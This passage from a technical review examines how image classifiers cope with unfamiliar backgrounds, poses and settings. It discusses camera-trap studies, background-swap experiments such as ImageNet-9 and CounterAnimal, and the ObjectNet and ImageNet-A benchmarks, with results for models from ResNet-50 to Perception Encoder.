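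The largest recent comparison, *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026), covers 546 cameras. It tested BioCLIP 2, a newer version of the biological model, without training it on the individual sites, but gave it a list of the species to expect at each one. Accuracy, averaged over species, was above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at 162. The model's confidence only moderately predicted its accuracy at a site, so average accuracy over many locations is a poor guide to accuracy at a new one.

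Jeon and colleagues also found that conditions at a single location change from month to month, including the vegetation, weather and mix of species. The alternating days in the 2018 experiment had largely hidden these changes. At 20 of the cameras, the researchers fine-tuned the model on all labelled pictures so far and tested it on the next period. Accuracy averaged 53.2%, compared with 75.8% without fine-tuning. A method that changes fewer of the network's weights and corrects for rare species raised accuracy to 82.2%. The same method reached 90.4% when the training pictures came from every period, including the test periods.

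## The same object on a different background

In new photographs, like those in the camera-trap tests, the animal differs as well as the background. If a researcher instead cuts a cow out of a meadow photo and pastes it onto a beach, the cow's pixels stay the same, so any change in the classifier's answer must come from the rest of the picture. The rest of the picture includes traces of the pasting, and a good experiment has to separate their effect from the effect of the new background.

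### Nine classes with interchangeable backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built such a test from ImageNet. They merged its fine categories into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. They needed broad classes because too few photographs in each original category came with a box marking the object. ImageNet-9, the resulting dataset, has 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class. They used a program called GrabCut to separate each object from its background, then removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand.

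They then made several versions of the pictures. For the background-only version, they covered the box around the object with copies of a strip of the surrounding scenery. They avoided software that fills gaps automatically, because it might have learned to fill a hole in a flower with an insect. They also pasted objects cut from other photographs onto these backgrounds. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network with 50 layers, after training on all the ImageNet photographs in the nine classes.

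| Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 89.9% |
| Object on black | 84.1% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% |
| Object on a background from the next class in the list | 71.2% |
| Background only | 43.6% |

Random guessing would score 11.1%, so the scenery alone gives away a good deal about the class.

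Xiao and colleagues measure dependence on the background by the accuracy gap between same-class and random-class backgrounds, which is 14.3 points here. Both sets contain pasted objects with rough edges and can include slivers of the original scenery around the outline. The sets differ only in which class supplied the new background, so the effects of cutting and pasting largely cancel out. Comparing random backgrounds with the original photographs would have given a gap of 20.7 points, but that figure would have included accuracy lost to the cutting and pasting.

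These traces can help a network identify the object. A network trained only on objects against black backgrounds scored about 23% on background-only pictures, apparently because the size of the covered area was a clue to the object's size.

The gap of 14.3 points is probably an underestimate, because the randomly chosen background class is sometimes the object's own, and because the classes are so broad that a desert lizard in a swamp still counts as a reptile on a reptile background. The gap ranged from 13 to 22 points for networks trained on the nine classes and from 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. Training with finer labels reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more pictures of the same classes hardly reduced it. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have smaller gaps, although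 they were also better at guessing the class from the background alone.

The researchers also looked for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made the classifier name the background's class. A single insect background had this effect on 52% of the non-insect objects. Because the search picked out the worst of many backgrounds, these results don't show how often a classifier would fail on ordinary pictures.

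### Unseen backgrounds and mismatched backgrounds

A background can be unhelpful to a classifier because it is new or because it usually appears with a different object. Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic generalisation with group invariant predictions*, tested the two cases separately. They took objects from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlines around the objects, and pasted them onto scenes from Places. In most training pictures, each of the nine object classes had its own kind of scene, but a minority used other scenes.

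One test set kept the familiar pairings of object and scene. A second used scenes that never appeared in training, which makes it a diversity shift. A third used the familiar scenes but paired them with objects from other classes. Even the minority pictures in training never showed an object in another class's usual scene, so these pairings were new and the third test is a compositional shift.

| Accuracy (%) | Familiar pairings | Unseen backgrounds | Mismatched backgrounds |
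|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.1 | 45.3 | 29.2 |
| IRM | 80.9 | 45.2 | 28.8 |
| GroupDRO | 76.1 | 43.7 | 31.8 |
| Feature matching | 79.6 | 49.4 | 35.9 |
| Ahmed and colleagues' method | 75.0 | 46.1 | 36.3 |
| The same, given the true groups | 70.6 | 48.1 | 42.7 |

With ordinary training, accuracy fell by 36 points on unseen backgrounds and 52 on mismatched ones. An unseen background removes a cue the network relied on and introduces new scenery, whereas a mismatched background is familiar but associated with a wrong answer. The unseen scenes may be harder or easier to separate from the objects than the familiar ones, so the comparison is imperfect. But the order was the same when the researchers used plain colours as backgrounds, with accuracy of 90.6% on familiar pairings, 26.8% on new colours and 1.1% on mismatched colours. The last figure is far below chance, so the network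 must have been classifying by colour almost every time.

The drops are so large partly because Ahmed and colleagues built a strong bias into the training set and chose scenes with distinctive colours or textures. Their results are better evidence for which kind of shift causes the larger drop than for how large either drop would be in ordinary photographs.

Their training method, predictive group invariance, needs to know which pictures follow the usual pairing and which break it. An existing technique infers this after one pass through the training data, from the bias that the network has picked up by then. It put 80% of the COCO and Places pictures in the right group. The method then adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

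loss = classification loss + λ × Σ_c D(average prediction for the minority of class c, average prediction for the majority of class c)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a half-trained network assigns "cow" an average probability of 0.95 for cows on grass but only 0.6 for cows elsewhere. The penalty pushes the network towards features that produce similar predictions for both groups.

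The method gained 7 points on mismatched backgrounds and less than 1 on unseen ones, but lost 6 on familiar pairings. Matching the distributions of the features themselves worked almost as well on mismatched backgrounds and better on the other two tests. The researchers' own method did much better on mismatched backgrounds when they supplied the true groups, so part of the difficulty is finding the pictures that break the pattern. They tuned the methods on a validation set that included mismatched pairings, which a developer may not have.

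The content of the minority of training images that break the usual pairing of object and background can matter more than the training method. In an experiment with coloured handwritten digits, 80% of each digit's training images had that digit's own colour. Accuracy on mismatched colours was 38.7% when the other 20% had unrelated colours, but rose to 97.6% with ordinary training when they had the colours of other digits. From those few examples, the network learned that colour doesn't determine the digit. Backgrounds as complex as real scenes might require more such examples.

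### CLIP and animals on uncommon backgrounds

The networks in these experiments were trained on at most about a million photographs. CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, which probably include many cows on beaches, and it did far better than earlier models on the variants of ImageNet that researchers used to test robustness. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) suspected that those tests targeted the weaknesses of models trained on ImageNet, so they built a test that targeted CLIP's weaknesses, described in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*.

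The photographs in the CounterAnimal dataset come from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. The researchers collected the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each of many ImageNet animals, removed unclear pictures and labelled each background by hand with one of 14 terms, such as snow, grass or sky. They then used one CLIP model to classify the photographs from among all 1,000 ImageNet labels, and kept the animals for which accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, photographs on the background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and those on the background with the lowest became the "hard" group. The dataset has 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. Polar bears, for example, are easy on snow (97.6% accuracy) and hard on grass (70.9%).

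The model used to select the photographs was a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images. A ViT, or vision transformer, cuts a picture into square patches and relates them to one another. The letter in the model's name gives its size (B for base, L for large, H for huge), and the number gives the patch width in pixels. This model's accuracy fell from 67.1% on the easy photographs to 37.0% on the hard ones. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 fell from 85.4% to 70.3%. Networks trained on ImageNet also did worse on the hard photographs, but their drops tended to be smaller. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet lost 10.0 points, compared with 16.5 for OpenAI's CLIP model of the same design.

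Wang and colleagues found that larger CLIP models had smaller drops, while more training data did not reliably help. A ViT-B/16 dropped 20.9 points when trained on LAION-400M and 20.0 when trained on a version with two billion images. Training the same network on a more carefully filtered set, also of about two billion images, reduced the drop to 14.4 points. MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, two early vision-language models, dropped only 8 and 10 points, but they got fewer than half of even the easy photographs right.

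### What makes the hard photographs hard

A test built from one model's mistakes will tend to make that model look bad. Some of those mistakes are specific to the model or to the wording of the labels, and they won't recur elsewhere. Wang and colleagues checked for this by repeating the selection with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table gives the drop in accuracy from easy to hard photographs in both versions.

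| Drop in percentage points | Selected with CLIP | Selected with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (the first selector) | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 15.1 | 14.1 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 (the second selector) | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ImageNet ConvNeXt-L | 7.7 | 12.7 |

The model used to select each set has an accuracy drop 10 to 12 points larger on that set than on the other. Which of the two ViT-B/16 models has the larger drop also depends on the set, so CounterAnimal can't show that CLIP relies on backgrounds more than ImageNet models do. Wang and colleagues interpret this reversal as a sign that each family of models has learned different spurious correlations, which may be partly true. OpenAI's models, which weren't used to select either set, lost 14 to 17 points on both.

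The wording of the labels also matters. Wang and colleagues had used a single phrase, "A photo of", followed by the animal's name. When they averaged over 80 phrasings, the first selector's drop shrank from 30.2 to 23.5 points, and they concluded that their procedure had overfitted mainly to the phrase. For some animals, the supposedly hard background became the easier one. For example, a CLIP ViT-B/16 recognised 85% of beavers on grass (the "hard" background) and 76% in water.

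The groups are somewhat related to how common the backgrounds are. Wang and colleagues used a search tool for a large LAION collection to count pictures of 44 of the animals on each background. The easy background was more common for 36 of them, although many of the counts were tiny.

A more basic objection is that CounterAnimal compares different photographs, so the animals can differ as well as the backgrounds. An animal in a tree may be smaller or partly hidden compared with the same species in the sky. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested this by outlining the objects with a segmentation program, replacing everything else with grey and cropping the picture to the animal. If the background caused the whole difference, the two groups should then have been equally easy to classify. For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the gap only fell from 15.0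 points to 8.5. Even that reduction may not be due to the background alone, because cropping also enlarges small animals.

In a second version, the researchers used AlphaCLIP, a modified model that takes the outline as an extra input, and the gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This result is weaker evidence about the photographs, because AlphaCLIP still receives the background. In both versions, the researchers used the correct label to pick the right outline, so the experiments measure how well the models could do if the object were always selected correctly.

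In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) put the background's share much lower. Their method groups similar patches of a picture, blocks one group at a time from influencing CLIP's summary of the picture, and measures how far the match with the predicted label falls. An error counts as background-driven if the influential patches lie mostly outside the animal. A CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but only 6.2% and 7.3% of these errors were background-driven. Background-driven errors therefore occurred on 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, which accounts for about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate. In most of the errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

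This method probably misses some of the background's influence. If a model has used the animal to narrow the options to two kinds of snake, a little water in the frame might determine which one it picks. The animal would still account for most of the match, so the method would count the error as object-driven. The true share could lie anywhere between the two estimates, but neither supports blaming the background for most of CounterAnimal's gap.

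### Swaps with newer models

Rubinstein and colleagues measured 91.9% accuracy for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 on Xiao and colleagues' pictures with random-class backgrounds, compared with 75.6% for the ResNet-50 of 2020. This is a large improvement, but ViT-L/14's pairing gap is unknown without its score on same-class backgrounds.

Agarwal and colleagues made a larger test, COVAR, by using an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in front of 20 kinds of background. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored an average of 23.8 points lower on the 33,000 resulting pictures than on the original photographs. The drop was very small for a few classes and more than 50 points for others. Because the comparison is with the original photographs rather than edited pictures on suitable backgrounds, the average combines the effect of the pairing with any damage done by the editing.

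Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, avoid this problem by comparing pasted pictures with other pasted pictures. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with a program under human supervision, and inserted objects from 918 classes. Instead of sorting backgrounds into right and wrong, they ranked them by how closely the class of the original photograph resembled that of the inserted object. The final layer of a classifier holds one vector u for each class, and the distance between two classes i and j is:

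d(i, j) = 1 − cos(u_i, u_j)

The distance between two classes is small when their vectors point in similar directions. The researchers put the distances from ten ImageNet networks on a common scale and averaged them.

All 35 models tested, including CLIP models, became less accurate as the distance grew. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points between the closest and the most distant pairings. The trend remained after controlling for the object's size and position, and in a separate sample of 30,000 pictures it also remained after controlling for visible seams. So models from 2021 onwards still lose accuracy because of the pairing itself. The loss is similar in size to the one found in 2020, but the two tests use different classes and backgrounds, so they can't be compared exactly.

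"Distant" here means distant for a classifier. Bersch and colleagues found the same decline when they measured distance with classifiers built on independently trained features, but not when they used distances between class names or positions in WordNet. Recognition accuracy fell in most natural scenes as the object became less related to the background, but it rose for a minority of backgrounds, more often ones with buildings, rooms or other human surroundings. The researchers suggest that natural scenes create stronger expectations because they look more alike.

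They also examined a ViT-B/16 to see where it lost information about the object. In some failures, many patches still carried evidence for the right class, but the network's final summary did not reflect it. A procedure that took the patches into account raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the pictures used to develop it. But in most of the extra errors at large distances, few patches carried evidence for the object.

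Further training can also make CLIP depend on the background when it did not before. Wang and colleagues pasted COCO objects from nine classes onto coloured backgrounds, and in their training images 80% of each class shared one colour. Before fine-tuning on these images, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 got 73.1% right with the usual colours and 71.2% with reassigned ones. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose to 97.9% on the usual colours and fell to 21.0% on the reassigned ones. Accuracy on reassigned colours was even lower, at 1.7%, when the captions named the colour, although this might have been expected to help the model keep object and background apart.

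*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), a comparison of 89 models, found that training a new final layer on ImageNet, on top of an unchanged CLIP network, markedly reduced the model's robustness to missing context. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, and larger CLIP models more robust than smaller ones. Web-scale training seems to weaken the dependence on backgrounds without removing it, and training on a small biased dataset can strengthen it again.

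### When relying on the background is an error

It's not obvious that a classifier should ignore the background. People use context too, particularly when an object is blurred or partly hidden, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. In their analysis, one network needed the background to classify about 35% of the original test photographs correctly, and the background misled it on only about 3%. The first figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers tested whether the object alone was enough by pasting it onto a random background, which itself causes errors, but the background still helped far more often than it hurt on photographs like those in training.

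Bayes' rule determines how much weight a classifier should give the background. In the training set where 95% of cows stand on grass and 95% of camels on sand, sand alone makes a camel 19 times as likely as a cow. If, within each class, an animal's appearance doesn't depend on where it stands, the odds from the animal and the background can be multiplied. On sand, a blurred shape that favours "cow" by 3 to 1 should still be classified as a camel, at odds of about 6 to 1. A sharp view that favours "cow" by 1,000 to 1 should be classified as a cow, at about 53 to 1. A classifier that labels the sharp cow "camel" has given the background more weight than its own training data justify.

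Some of the measured failures are of this kind. The ResNet-50 in the first table recognised 84.1% of the objects on black backgrounds but only 75.6% on random ones. So for at least 8.5% of the objects, the network answered correctly from the cut-out alone but got it wrong when scenery was added. Clutter may explain some of these errors, because it makes outlines harder to find, but accuracy fell further, to 71.2%, on consistently wrong backgrounds, which suggests that misleading evidence also contributes.

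When the cow is blurred, however, "camel" is the best guess as long as cows rarely stand on sand. That inference was sound in training, but it gives bad answers if someone uses the classifier on a coast where cows often stand on sand. The mistake is to assume that cows will be as rare on sand there as they were in the training images.

A missing combination makes the problem harder because the training data contain no evidence that cows can stand on sand. Ahmed and colleagues make a similar point with chairs. If every chair in the training set is red, redness is a reasonable rule for recognising chairs, and arguably the simplest. But if a few chairs are not red and every chair has a back and legs, the exceptions show which features to prefer. Without such exceptions, the preference for shape must come from elsewhere, such as earlier training on broader data or a developer's knowledge of what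 "chair" means.

Reducing a classifier's dependence on the background can make it less accurate on familiar pairings of object and scene, and the results on COCO and Places allow a rough calculation of when the trade is worthwhile. Suppose that every picture shows either a familiar or a mismatched pairing, and that all errors are equally bad. Ahmed and colleagues' method loses 6.1 points on familiar pairings and gains 7.1 on mismatched ones, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than 46% of the pictures are mismatched. Feature matching loses 1.4 points and gains 6.7, so it improves overall accuracy above about 18%. Few applications would reach the 46% threshold. But errors are rarely equally bad, and a system that warns a town about polar bears has to recognise them on grass and tarmac, however few such pictures it receives.

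The answer can also differ between classes within one model. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, the loss of accuracy without the usual context varied greatly from class to class, and different models tended to do poorly on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69. A developer therefore can't learn much from an average over 1,000 classes about the few that an application needs, and those few are worth testing on the backgrounds where a mistake would do the most harm.

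## Everyday objects in unusual positions and settings

Pasting an object onto a new background leaves the object's pixels unchanged, but real objects also lie on their sides, face away from the camera or sit among other things. In 2019, two groups published sets of unedited photographs on which networks trained on ImageNet did far worse than on ImageNet's own test pictures. People took the ObjectNet photographs at home, following instructions. Researchers collected the ImageNet-A photographs from the web and kept some that an existing network got wrong. Both sets include unusual pairings of objects and scenes, but they also differ from ImageNet in other ways, and researchers have disagreed about how much each difference matters.

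### Photographs taken to order

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) argue in *ObjectNet* that photographs people share online show objects in typical places and poses. To collect less typical photographs, they hired 5,982 people through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person picked an object they had at home from a short list. A phone app then specified a room to put it in (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of 50 rotations, and a camera angle (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees).

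The app explained the rotation by showing a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, turning into the desired position. It then laid the box over the camera's view as a guide. It did not show example photographs, which might have steered people towards typical chairs. Contributors could match the rotation to within about 20 degrees.

Because the app chose the room, rotation and viewpoint at random, they should reveal little about what the object is. Barbu and colleagues discarded about half of the 95,824 photographs, often because someone had photographed a screen instead of a real object. The final 50,000 photographs cover 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. The licence forbids training on them, and each has a one-pixel red border to help people find copies in other datasets.

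The researchers tested six ImageNet-trained networks from 2012 to 2018 on the 113 shared classes. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. The newer networks did better on both sets, but the gap stayed about the same. Seven people asked to identify the objects in the photographs got about 95% right.

To measure each instruction's effect, Barbu and colleagues broke down the results of one network, ResNet-152. For each class, they ranked the rooms from highest to lowest accuracy, then averaged the ranked results over all classes. They did the same for rotations and viewpoints. The gap between the best and worst conditions was about 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for viewpoints. They concluded that the three together account for much of the drop in accuracy, and that choosing only the better conditions would restore most of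 what was lost.

These figures are probably too high, because ranking the conditions separately for each class turns chance differences into a gap. If every room were equally hard and ResNet-152 always had a 29% chance of being right, its average on the shared classes, chance alone would produce a gap of about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, given about 40 photographs per class in each room. For the three viewpoints, the gap would be about 10 points. The true chance effect is somewhat smaller, since ResNet-152 is almost always wrong on some classes and mostly right on others, but it could still explain most of the reported gap between rooms. Ranking the conditions on half of the photographs and measuring the gap on the other half would avoid the problem.

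Barbu and colleagues also retrained ResNet-152's last layer on some of the photographs, making a one-time exception to their licence, which forbids training on them. Accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39% with 8 examples per class, 45% with 16 and 50% with 64. In an earlier study of 11 other datasets, 8 examples per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points. Barbu and colleagues take the smaller gain as a sign that the difficulty comes from the varied poses and places rather than from a quirk of the photographs. The comparison is loose, though, because ResNet-152 had already been trained on the shared classes. Retraining only the last layer also can't recover information that the earlier layers have discarded.

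### Cropping to the object

A typical ImageNet photograph shows one object fairly close up, while many ObjectNet photographs show a whole corner of a room. Borji (2021) argues in *Contemplating real-world object classification* that the original test therefore mixed the task of finding the right object among several with the task of recognising it. He drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 photographs of the classes shared by the two datasets and gave the networks only the contents of the boxes.

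Accuracy on crops was 10 to 15 points higher than the published figures for whole photographs. In Borji's own code, cropping raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points, but from a lower starting point, possibly because he did not average over several altered copies of each picture. Accuracy on bananas rose from 26.9% on whole photographs to 70.3% on crops. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) found that cropping to Borji's boxes also helped larger networks trained on more data.

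Borji's crops show that much of the original fall in accuracy did not come from pose, because an upside-down chair is still upside down after cropping. Clutter may not have caused that part of the fall either, because cropping also enlarges the object, as it did with the camera traps. If a network recognises a frying pan on a bed only after cropping, the earlier error may have come from the bed, the lamp next to it or the pan's small size.

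Another of Borji's experiments suggests that the background inside the box matters less than what lies outside it. He fine-tuned three copies of a small network on photographs of ten classes from COCO. Accuracy was 66.9% with whole photographs, 78.0% with boxes and 80.3% with the object cut out along its outline. The difference between the last two is about seven of the 300 test pictures. Each copy was tested on the same kind of picture it had been fine-tuned on, so a mismatch in framing can't explain the gain from boxes.

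Even after cropping, a large gap remained: Borji estimates that a gain of 30 points over the published results would still leave accuracy on ObjectNet at least 15 points below accuracy on ImageNet. Unusual poses and viewpoints probably explain part of this gap, as do objects that look unlike the rest of their class, hands covering the object, poor light and some wrong labels. Some classes are also easy to confuse, such as bath towels, bed sheets and dishcloths. Borji compared cropped ObjectNet pictures with whole ImageNet pictures, so if cropping also helps on ImageNet, the gap would be larger with both sets cropped.

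Framing affects accuracy on ImageNet. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave networks 324 differently enlarged, shrunk and shifted versions of each picture and counted a success if the network classified any version correctly. ResNet-50's score rose from 75.8% to 96.8% on ImageNet and from 36.2% to 76.8% on ObjectNet. With so many attempts, some successes are luck, so the higher scores are upper limits. Objects in ObjectNet were usually near the middle of the picture, and versions taken from the centre scored up to 23 points higher than those taken from other positions. Enlarging the centre of each picture raised the accuracy of every ImageNet-trained network tested, but not that of CLIP.

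ObjectNet isn't a clean test of new combinations, because its photographs also differ from ImageNet's in their overall setting. In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) measured how closely the pictures in each set match the word "indoors" and found a large difference, as expected since ObjectNet's photographs were taken in homes. This difference would exist even if every object were in its usual room. In the terms used for the camera traps, ObjectNet probably mixes diversity shift with correlation shift.

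### Photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong

For ImageNet-A, introduced in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) searched sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist for photographs that are hard for classifiers, without specifying the room or the object's rotation. They chose 200 ImageNet classes so that mistakes would be serious, such as labelling a Persian cat as a candle, rather than confusions between two similar terriers.

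The researchers ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph. They removed the photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class a confidence above 15%. They then limited each type of confusion to 15 photographs, so that a common mistake such as cat for lynx would not dominate, and picked clear pictures by hand. For dragonflies, they began with 81,413 photographs. The first filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and they chose 80 of those. The finished set has 7,500 photographs, and the researchers estimate that people classify about 90% of them correctly.

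Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate images and described several kinds of mistake. Some involve things that often appear together in training. The networks strongly associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels, dumpsters with garbage trucks, wood with nails, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. In these errors, the network names an object that usually accompanies the scenery or equipment in the picture, as when it labels a green meadow "cow".

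Other mistakes have less to do with context. The networks confused tricycles with bicycles and digital clocks with keyboards, and they mistook thin lines spreading from a centre for harvestmen, which are long-legged arachnids. They labelled different frames of a swimming alligator "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". Hendrycks and colleagues did not count how many photographs involve each kind of mistake, so a low score on ImageNet-A doesn't show how often a network relies on learned pairings.

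Framing also affects accuracy. Taesiri and colleagues raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 0.09% to 14.58% just by enlarging each picture and keeping the centre. Some increase is expected after any change, because the set consists of pictures that this kind of network got wrong in their original form. But a ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch reached only 2.17%, so chance does not explain the whole gain. Many of the objects were probably too small in the frame.

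### What selection by one network does to the score

ResNet-50 scored near zero because Hendrycks and colleagues removed the pictures it classified correctly, including 89% of the dragonflies in the first step. Its score therefore doesn't show that it fails on most pictures of this kind. Other networks also did poorly on the set. DenseNet-121, which has a different design, scored about 2%, and the best network tested, a vision transformer called DeiT-base, scored 28.2%. Ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on standard ImageNet photographs of the same classes.

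Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 networks in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). They found that the relationship between ImageNet and ImageNet-A accuracy changed sharply at ResNet-50, the network whose errors were used to select ImageNet-A's images. Networks with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A (0.5%, with 200 classes). Above that level, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. On datasets not filtered this way, including ObjectNet, the initial drop in accuracy was smaller and later networks closed the gap more slowly.

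The bend makes sense if ImageNet-A contains many pictures that are only slightly too hard for ResNet-50. A somewhat better network would get many of them right, so its score would rise quickly even if it handled unusual scenes in much the same way. ImageNet-A also leaves out every picture that ResNet-50 got right but a newer model would get wrong, so it is poorly suited to finding any different misleading pairings that later models have learned. CounterAnimal, which was built from CLIP's mistakes, is likewise poorly suited to finding misleading pairings that affect other models but not CLIP.

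Taori and colleagues also proposed a way to separate robustness from general accuracy. They fitted a curve to the results of ordinary networks, which predicts accuracy on a shifted test set from accuracy on ImageNet. The difference between a network's actual and predicted score is its effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted pictures − accuracy predicted from ImageNet

ImageNet accuracy explained about 95% of the variation in ObjectNet accuracy among ordinary networks. Most methods designed to make networks more robust did not raise their ObjectNet accuracy above what the curve predicted. Some networks trained on far more data did slightly better than predicted.

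### Scores from 2019 to 2026

CLIP broke this pattern by closing up to 75% of the accuracy gap between ImageNet and shifted sets of natural photographs, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced it. The table shows accuracy with a single guess per picture. Taesiri and colleagues measured the first two models, and Bolya, Huang and colleagues collected or measured the rest in *Perception Encoder* (2025). All the models except ResNet-50 learned to match pictures with text.

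| Model | Year | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 75.8% | 0.2% | 36.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 2021 | 75.0% | 71.3% | 66.3% |
| BASIC | 2021 | 85.7% | 85.6% | 82.3% |
| CoCa | 2022 | 86.3% | 90.2% | 82.7% |
| LiT-22B | 2023 | 85.9% | 90.1% | 87.6% |
| SigLIP 2 (g-opt) | 2025 | 85.0% | 90.5% | 88.0% |
| Perception Encoder (G) | 2025 | 85.4% | 92.6% | 88.2% |

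ResNet-50 and this CLIP model are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but CLIP is 30 points ahead on ObjectNet and 71 points ahead on ImageNet-A. The ObjectNet gap is a better measure of CLIP's advantage because ImageNet-A consists of images that ResNet-50 misclassified. Perception Encoder is six or seven points more accurate than BASIC on both ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, though the two models are almost equally accurate on ImageNet.

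Perception Encoder scored 92.6% on ImageNet-A, slightly above the estimated human accuracy of 90%, and most of the original drop in accuracy is gone. On ObjectNet, it scored 88.2% on the classes shared with ImageNet and 79.0% on all 313 classes. The 88.2% is higher than the model's 85.4% on ImageNet, but this doesn't mean that unusual poses have become easier than ordinary ones, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them hard to tell apart.

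Both sets remain in use. *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (November 2026) reports results of up to 91.3% on ObjectNet. But it gives some models almost 97% on ImageNet, 11 points more than Perception Encoder. It probably uses a more lenient measure, so its figures aren't comparable with those in the table.

Part of the progress came from training methods. Bolya and colleagues tested different ways of training on the same 2.3 billion captioned pictures. Heavier random cropping, changes of brightness and colour, and mirror images raised accuracy on ObjectNet by 2.4 points. Finishing training on larger versions of the pictures raised accuracy by 0.5 points on ImageNet and by an average of 1.4 points across six ImageNet-type tests, including ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Sharper input may help with small objects, which would fit the earlier findings about cropping.

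### Similar scenes in the training data

A network trained only on ImageNet learns from about 1.3 million pictures, and a researcher can search them for upside-down chairs. The newer models trained on billions of pictures from the web. ImageNet-A's photographs came from public websites, so some of these models may have trained on exact copies. Copies of ObjectNet's photographs are less likely because the photographs were new in 2019, but the web has many similar pictures, such as untidy bedrooms, second-hand goods photographed on the floor and kitchen tools seen from odd angles.

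Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested how much CLIP benefits from training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures. For each test picture, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set. They then took a large web collection, removed every picture that resembled a test picture more closely than its ImageNet match did, and trained CLIP on the rest. Accuracy fell on some of the test sets but stayed high overall. Close matches in the training data are therefore not the main reason for CLIP's lead over networks trained on ImageNet.

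This doesn't settle whether CLIP can recognise combinations it has never seen. The researchers measured similarity between whole pictures, using another CLIP model's features. A picture of a frying pan on a bed in a differently furnished room might be too dissimilar to be removed, but it would still teach the model that frying pans can lie on beds. The web collection was also much smaller than those used to train the best models of 2025.

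High scores on the two sets show that today's models recognise most of these objects in these photographs, which the networks of 2019 could not do. That may be all that matters to someone who wants to sort pictures of household goods. The scores also show that neural networks are, in general, capable of recognising objects in ordinary photographs of this kind.

An accuracy of 88.2% on ObjectNet's shared classes means about 2,200 wrong answers in 18,574 photographs, but it reveals little about where those errors lie. They could be spread evenly or concentrated on objects in the wrong room or lying upside down. ObjectNet records the requested room, rotation and viewpoint for every photograph, so researchers could check this for any new model, provided they avoid the ranking problem in the original breakdown. But even equal accuracy in every room would not show that a model can handle a combination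 missing from its training data, since that data may have included all of them. To test this, researchers have to choose the training pictures themselves and leave some combinations out.

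## Classifiers trained with some combinations withheld

To test a classifier on new combinations, researchers draw up a combination grid, train the classifier on some cells and test it on the rest. Here is a small example with shapes and colours.

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | train | train | test |
| Circle | test | train | train |
| Triangle | train | test | train |

The classifier trains on squares and on green objects, but never on a green square. If it recognises new pictures of red squares but fails on green squares, the cause can't be an unfamiliar shape or colour. Researchers therefore compare accuracy on new pictures of the combinations used in training with accuracy on the withheld combinations.

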